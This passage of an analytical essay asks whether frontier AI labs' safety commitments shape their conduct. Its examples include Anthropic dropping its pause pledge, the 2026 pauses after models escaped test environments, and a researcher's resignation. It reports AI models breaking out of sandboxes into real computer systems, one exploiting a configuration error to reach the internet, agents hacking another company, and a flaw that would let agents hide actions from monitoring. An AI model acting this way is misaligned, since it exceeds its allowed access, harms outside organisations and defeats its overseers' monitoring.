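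Anthropic also says that governments have acted slowly and that a single company may find the strictest safeguards impossible. It cites a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, says that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its rules by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the rules. It decided instead to publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. It will also publish risk reports every three to six months, and outside experts will review them in some circumstances.

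Anthropic's announcement explains the change without using the word "pause". But Firstpost reports that the company confirmed to Business Insider that it would no longer keep its commitment to pause, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

At first sight, this is the reverse of what happened at Los Alamos, where Feynman kept working after his reason for doing so had gone. Anthropic has dropped its plan to pause even though its reason for pausing remains. Models could still outgrow their safeguards, and Anthropic says it can no longer make a strong case that the biological risks are low.

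Anthropic can answer that it saw a pause only as a way to make the world safer. According to GovAI, the company now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. If Anthropic stopped alone and fell behind, less careful companies might lead. On this view, the pledge depended on the hope that others would follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, and some governments began to require companies to publish theirs, but the wider agreement Anthropic had hoped for never came.

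People had not always understood the pledge that way. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that the old text warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the post also admits that it was easy to think Anthropic had bound itself not to change course, and accepts that Anthropic is responsible for this impression. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post, a reader says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company, and that they urged him to hold Anthropic to it in almost every conversation on the subject.

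Those employees may well have believed it. If they worked at Anthropic because the policy would force it to pause, they lost that reason in February 2026. We could ask them what they did in March, as a small test of whether that reason had governed their conduct.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think the change broke the company's commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. That goes too far, because Anthropic changed the policy openly, under a provision the policy had always contained, and did so before reaching the higher levels, when it could have waited and quietly bent the rules.

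More importantly, though, the critics are right that if Anthropic drops a commitment to pause because its rivals haven't matched it, outsiders can't use its next commitment to predict what it will do under the same pressure. Competition was the most predictable pressure on the pledge, and a commitment to pause is useful mainly because it holds when a company would rather not pause.

### The pauses of 2026

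Later that year, both companies did pause some of their work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic also paused some training, saying it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

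In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own systems and resumed training on October 1, so the pause lasted at most a month.

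Even a short pause sets a company back in a close race, so something must have mattered more to OpenAI than speed that month. Any company, including one that makes ordinary software, would stop to repair a product that was getting into other people's computers, so the reason needn't have been fear of superintelligence. OpenAI also had legal reasons to be careful, because it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of them might sue. Publicity is a weaker explanation because a second escape is a strange thing to advertise, though a company does look better if it announces a pause before a journalist discovers the problem.

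We can learn more from how the pause ended. If OpenAI had stopped because it wasn't sure it could control smarter systems, we would expect it to wait for evidence that it could, and to let outsiders check. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on October 22 that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this, and OpenAI had already been training for three weeks. This looks more like a company fixing a security problem than one reconsidering how capable its models should become.

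OpenAI also shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, but a company has good commercial reasons not to sell a model it can't trust, whatever it believes about extinction. And the delay was short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by the start of December.

The reasons for other decisions that autumn are just as unclear. Curry (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay* that in September OpenAI ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. That may have been the real reason, but it was also a poor time to look for investors, because OpenAI's agents had hacked another company in the preceding months. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale in November, although its models had also escaped.

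On September 9, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has publicly warned about loss of control, to its board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website run by critics, describes the appointment as legal compliance and public relations. An agreement with California's attorney general required the foundation to add a director who didn't sit on the company's board, and it made the appointment about six weeks before the deadline. The agreement is a good explanation for the timing, but OpenAI could have complied by choosing someone less outspoken than a well-known pessimist. It may still have wanted the good press, and two independent directors out of 11 can't outvote the rest.

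One case fits the test fairly well. In August OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool now owned by Musk's company SpaceX, because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the companies made a new agreement in December, with stronger protections governing the use of the models. SpaceX apparently addressed OpenAI's stated concern, and OpenAI kept supplying the models. But neither company disclosed the financial terms, so OpenAI may also have got a better price.

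### Calls for everyone to slow down

Many people inside the companies wanted more than temporary fixes. In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which suggests that unease about the speed extends beyond a few safety researchers. But signing a letter with a thousand colleagues requires much less sacrifice than resigning, since everyone who signed could keep training models.

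Amodei then argued for controlling the pace of the whole industry in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. If Anthropic races only because others do, its chief executive should say this. He might also say it if he wanted rules to protect Anthropic's lead, or goodwill two months before a share sale. The essay fits all three motives, so we can't tell from it which he has. We could learn more if OpenAI and the other leading companies proposed a binding limit that outsiders could check. If Anthropic refused to join, fear of reckless rivals would no longer explain why it was racing. If it joined and gave something up to do so, we would have much better evidence that the fear was real.

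### A resignation two months before the money

Jacob Coxon, the colleague of Hubinger's who resigned that September, was 27. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. When he left, he wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

His resignation is stronger evidence than an essay because it probably cost him a great deal of money. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that staff receive their first shares after six. He would have reached six months in about November, when Anthropic went public. He also gained fame, which can start a new career, as his posts had more than 125 million views. But if he had mainly wanted attention, he could have waited eight weeks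 and received his shares as well.

Coxon told the news site Axios that he hadn't known Anthropic to compromise safety in order to beat competitors. But he worried about what would happen as the pressure increased, and thought people were using exaggerated fears of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster. His charge that neither company was acting responsibly is therefore more a forecast than a report of misconduct.

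Coxon also addressed why people who fear the technology still build it, in posts that the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ printed in translation in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He said many people at OpenAI haven't really absorbed the risks. He said people at Anthropic understand the risks well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. Coxon considered this belief arrogant and thought that anyone who acted on it would need extraordinary confidence that there was no better course. He was fairly hopeful about finding one, because incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement between American laboratories easier to reach.

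His description of Anthropic matches what its founders say about themselves, and he could have heard what colleagues said in private. But four months is a short time to get to know a company of several thousand, and someone who has just resigned has his own decision to justify. We also don't know why he did this work for three years before he stopped. He may have changed his mind after the incidents that summer, or he may have had doubts all along.

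*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, replied in public that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. He then stayed in his job, which can be consistent with what he said. His job is to find a plan for keeping the company's systems under control, so he has a reason to stay if there isn't one. The same lack of a plan would give a colleague who makes the systems more capable a reason to stop. Hubinger would face the conduct test if he decided that Anthropic was going to press ahead whether or not he found a plan.

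Coxon should face the same test. He said he left because of the race, and he asked for an agreement and perhaps a temporary halt to improving models. If the laboratories made and kept such an agreement, his stated reason for refusing to work there would be much weaker. If he then objected just as strongly on other grounds, we might suspect that the race had never been his only reason.

### Slowing down and thinking again

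A company slows down when it takes longer to reach the same goal, and reconsiders when it asks whether to pursue that goal at all and is prepared to change it or give it up. A laboratory could reconsider and still go ahead, for example after comparing superintelligence with narrower systems and publishing the comparison. Wilson and his colleagues at Los Alamos reconsidered and went ahead, while Feynman kept working without asking whether he should.

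By this standard, no frontier laboratory appears to have reconsidered its goal in public. OpenAI ended its pause once it had made its training more secure, and in their statement two months later its leaders still insisted on building smarter AI. Anthropic's new policy is written on the assumption that the company will build more capable models, and describes how it will manage their risks. Amodei says he has asked himself whether to work in the field at all. That deserves some credit, but he describes it as a personal question, not one his company still treats as open.

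OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence, in the same statement, comes closest to an exception. So far, OpenAI has only said that there should be a limit. If it set one for its own systems and named the point at which it would stop, it would have changed its goal.

Rotblat took years to change his goal after he left Los Alamos. He went back to nuclear physics in Liverpool, and Wellerstein mentions Brown's finding that Rotblat taught for some years people who he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme. He did not move to a London medical college until 1950, when he had decided to work on uses of physics that would definitely help people. A laboratory that followed his example would give up on general systems and build narrow ones for designing drugs or reading scans. Several companies already make such tools, but none of the frontier laboratories has offered to make them instead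 of superintelligence.
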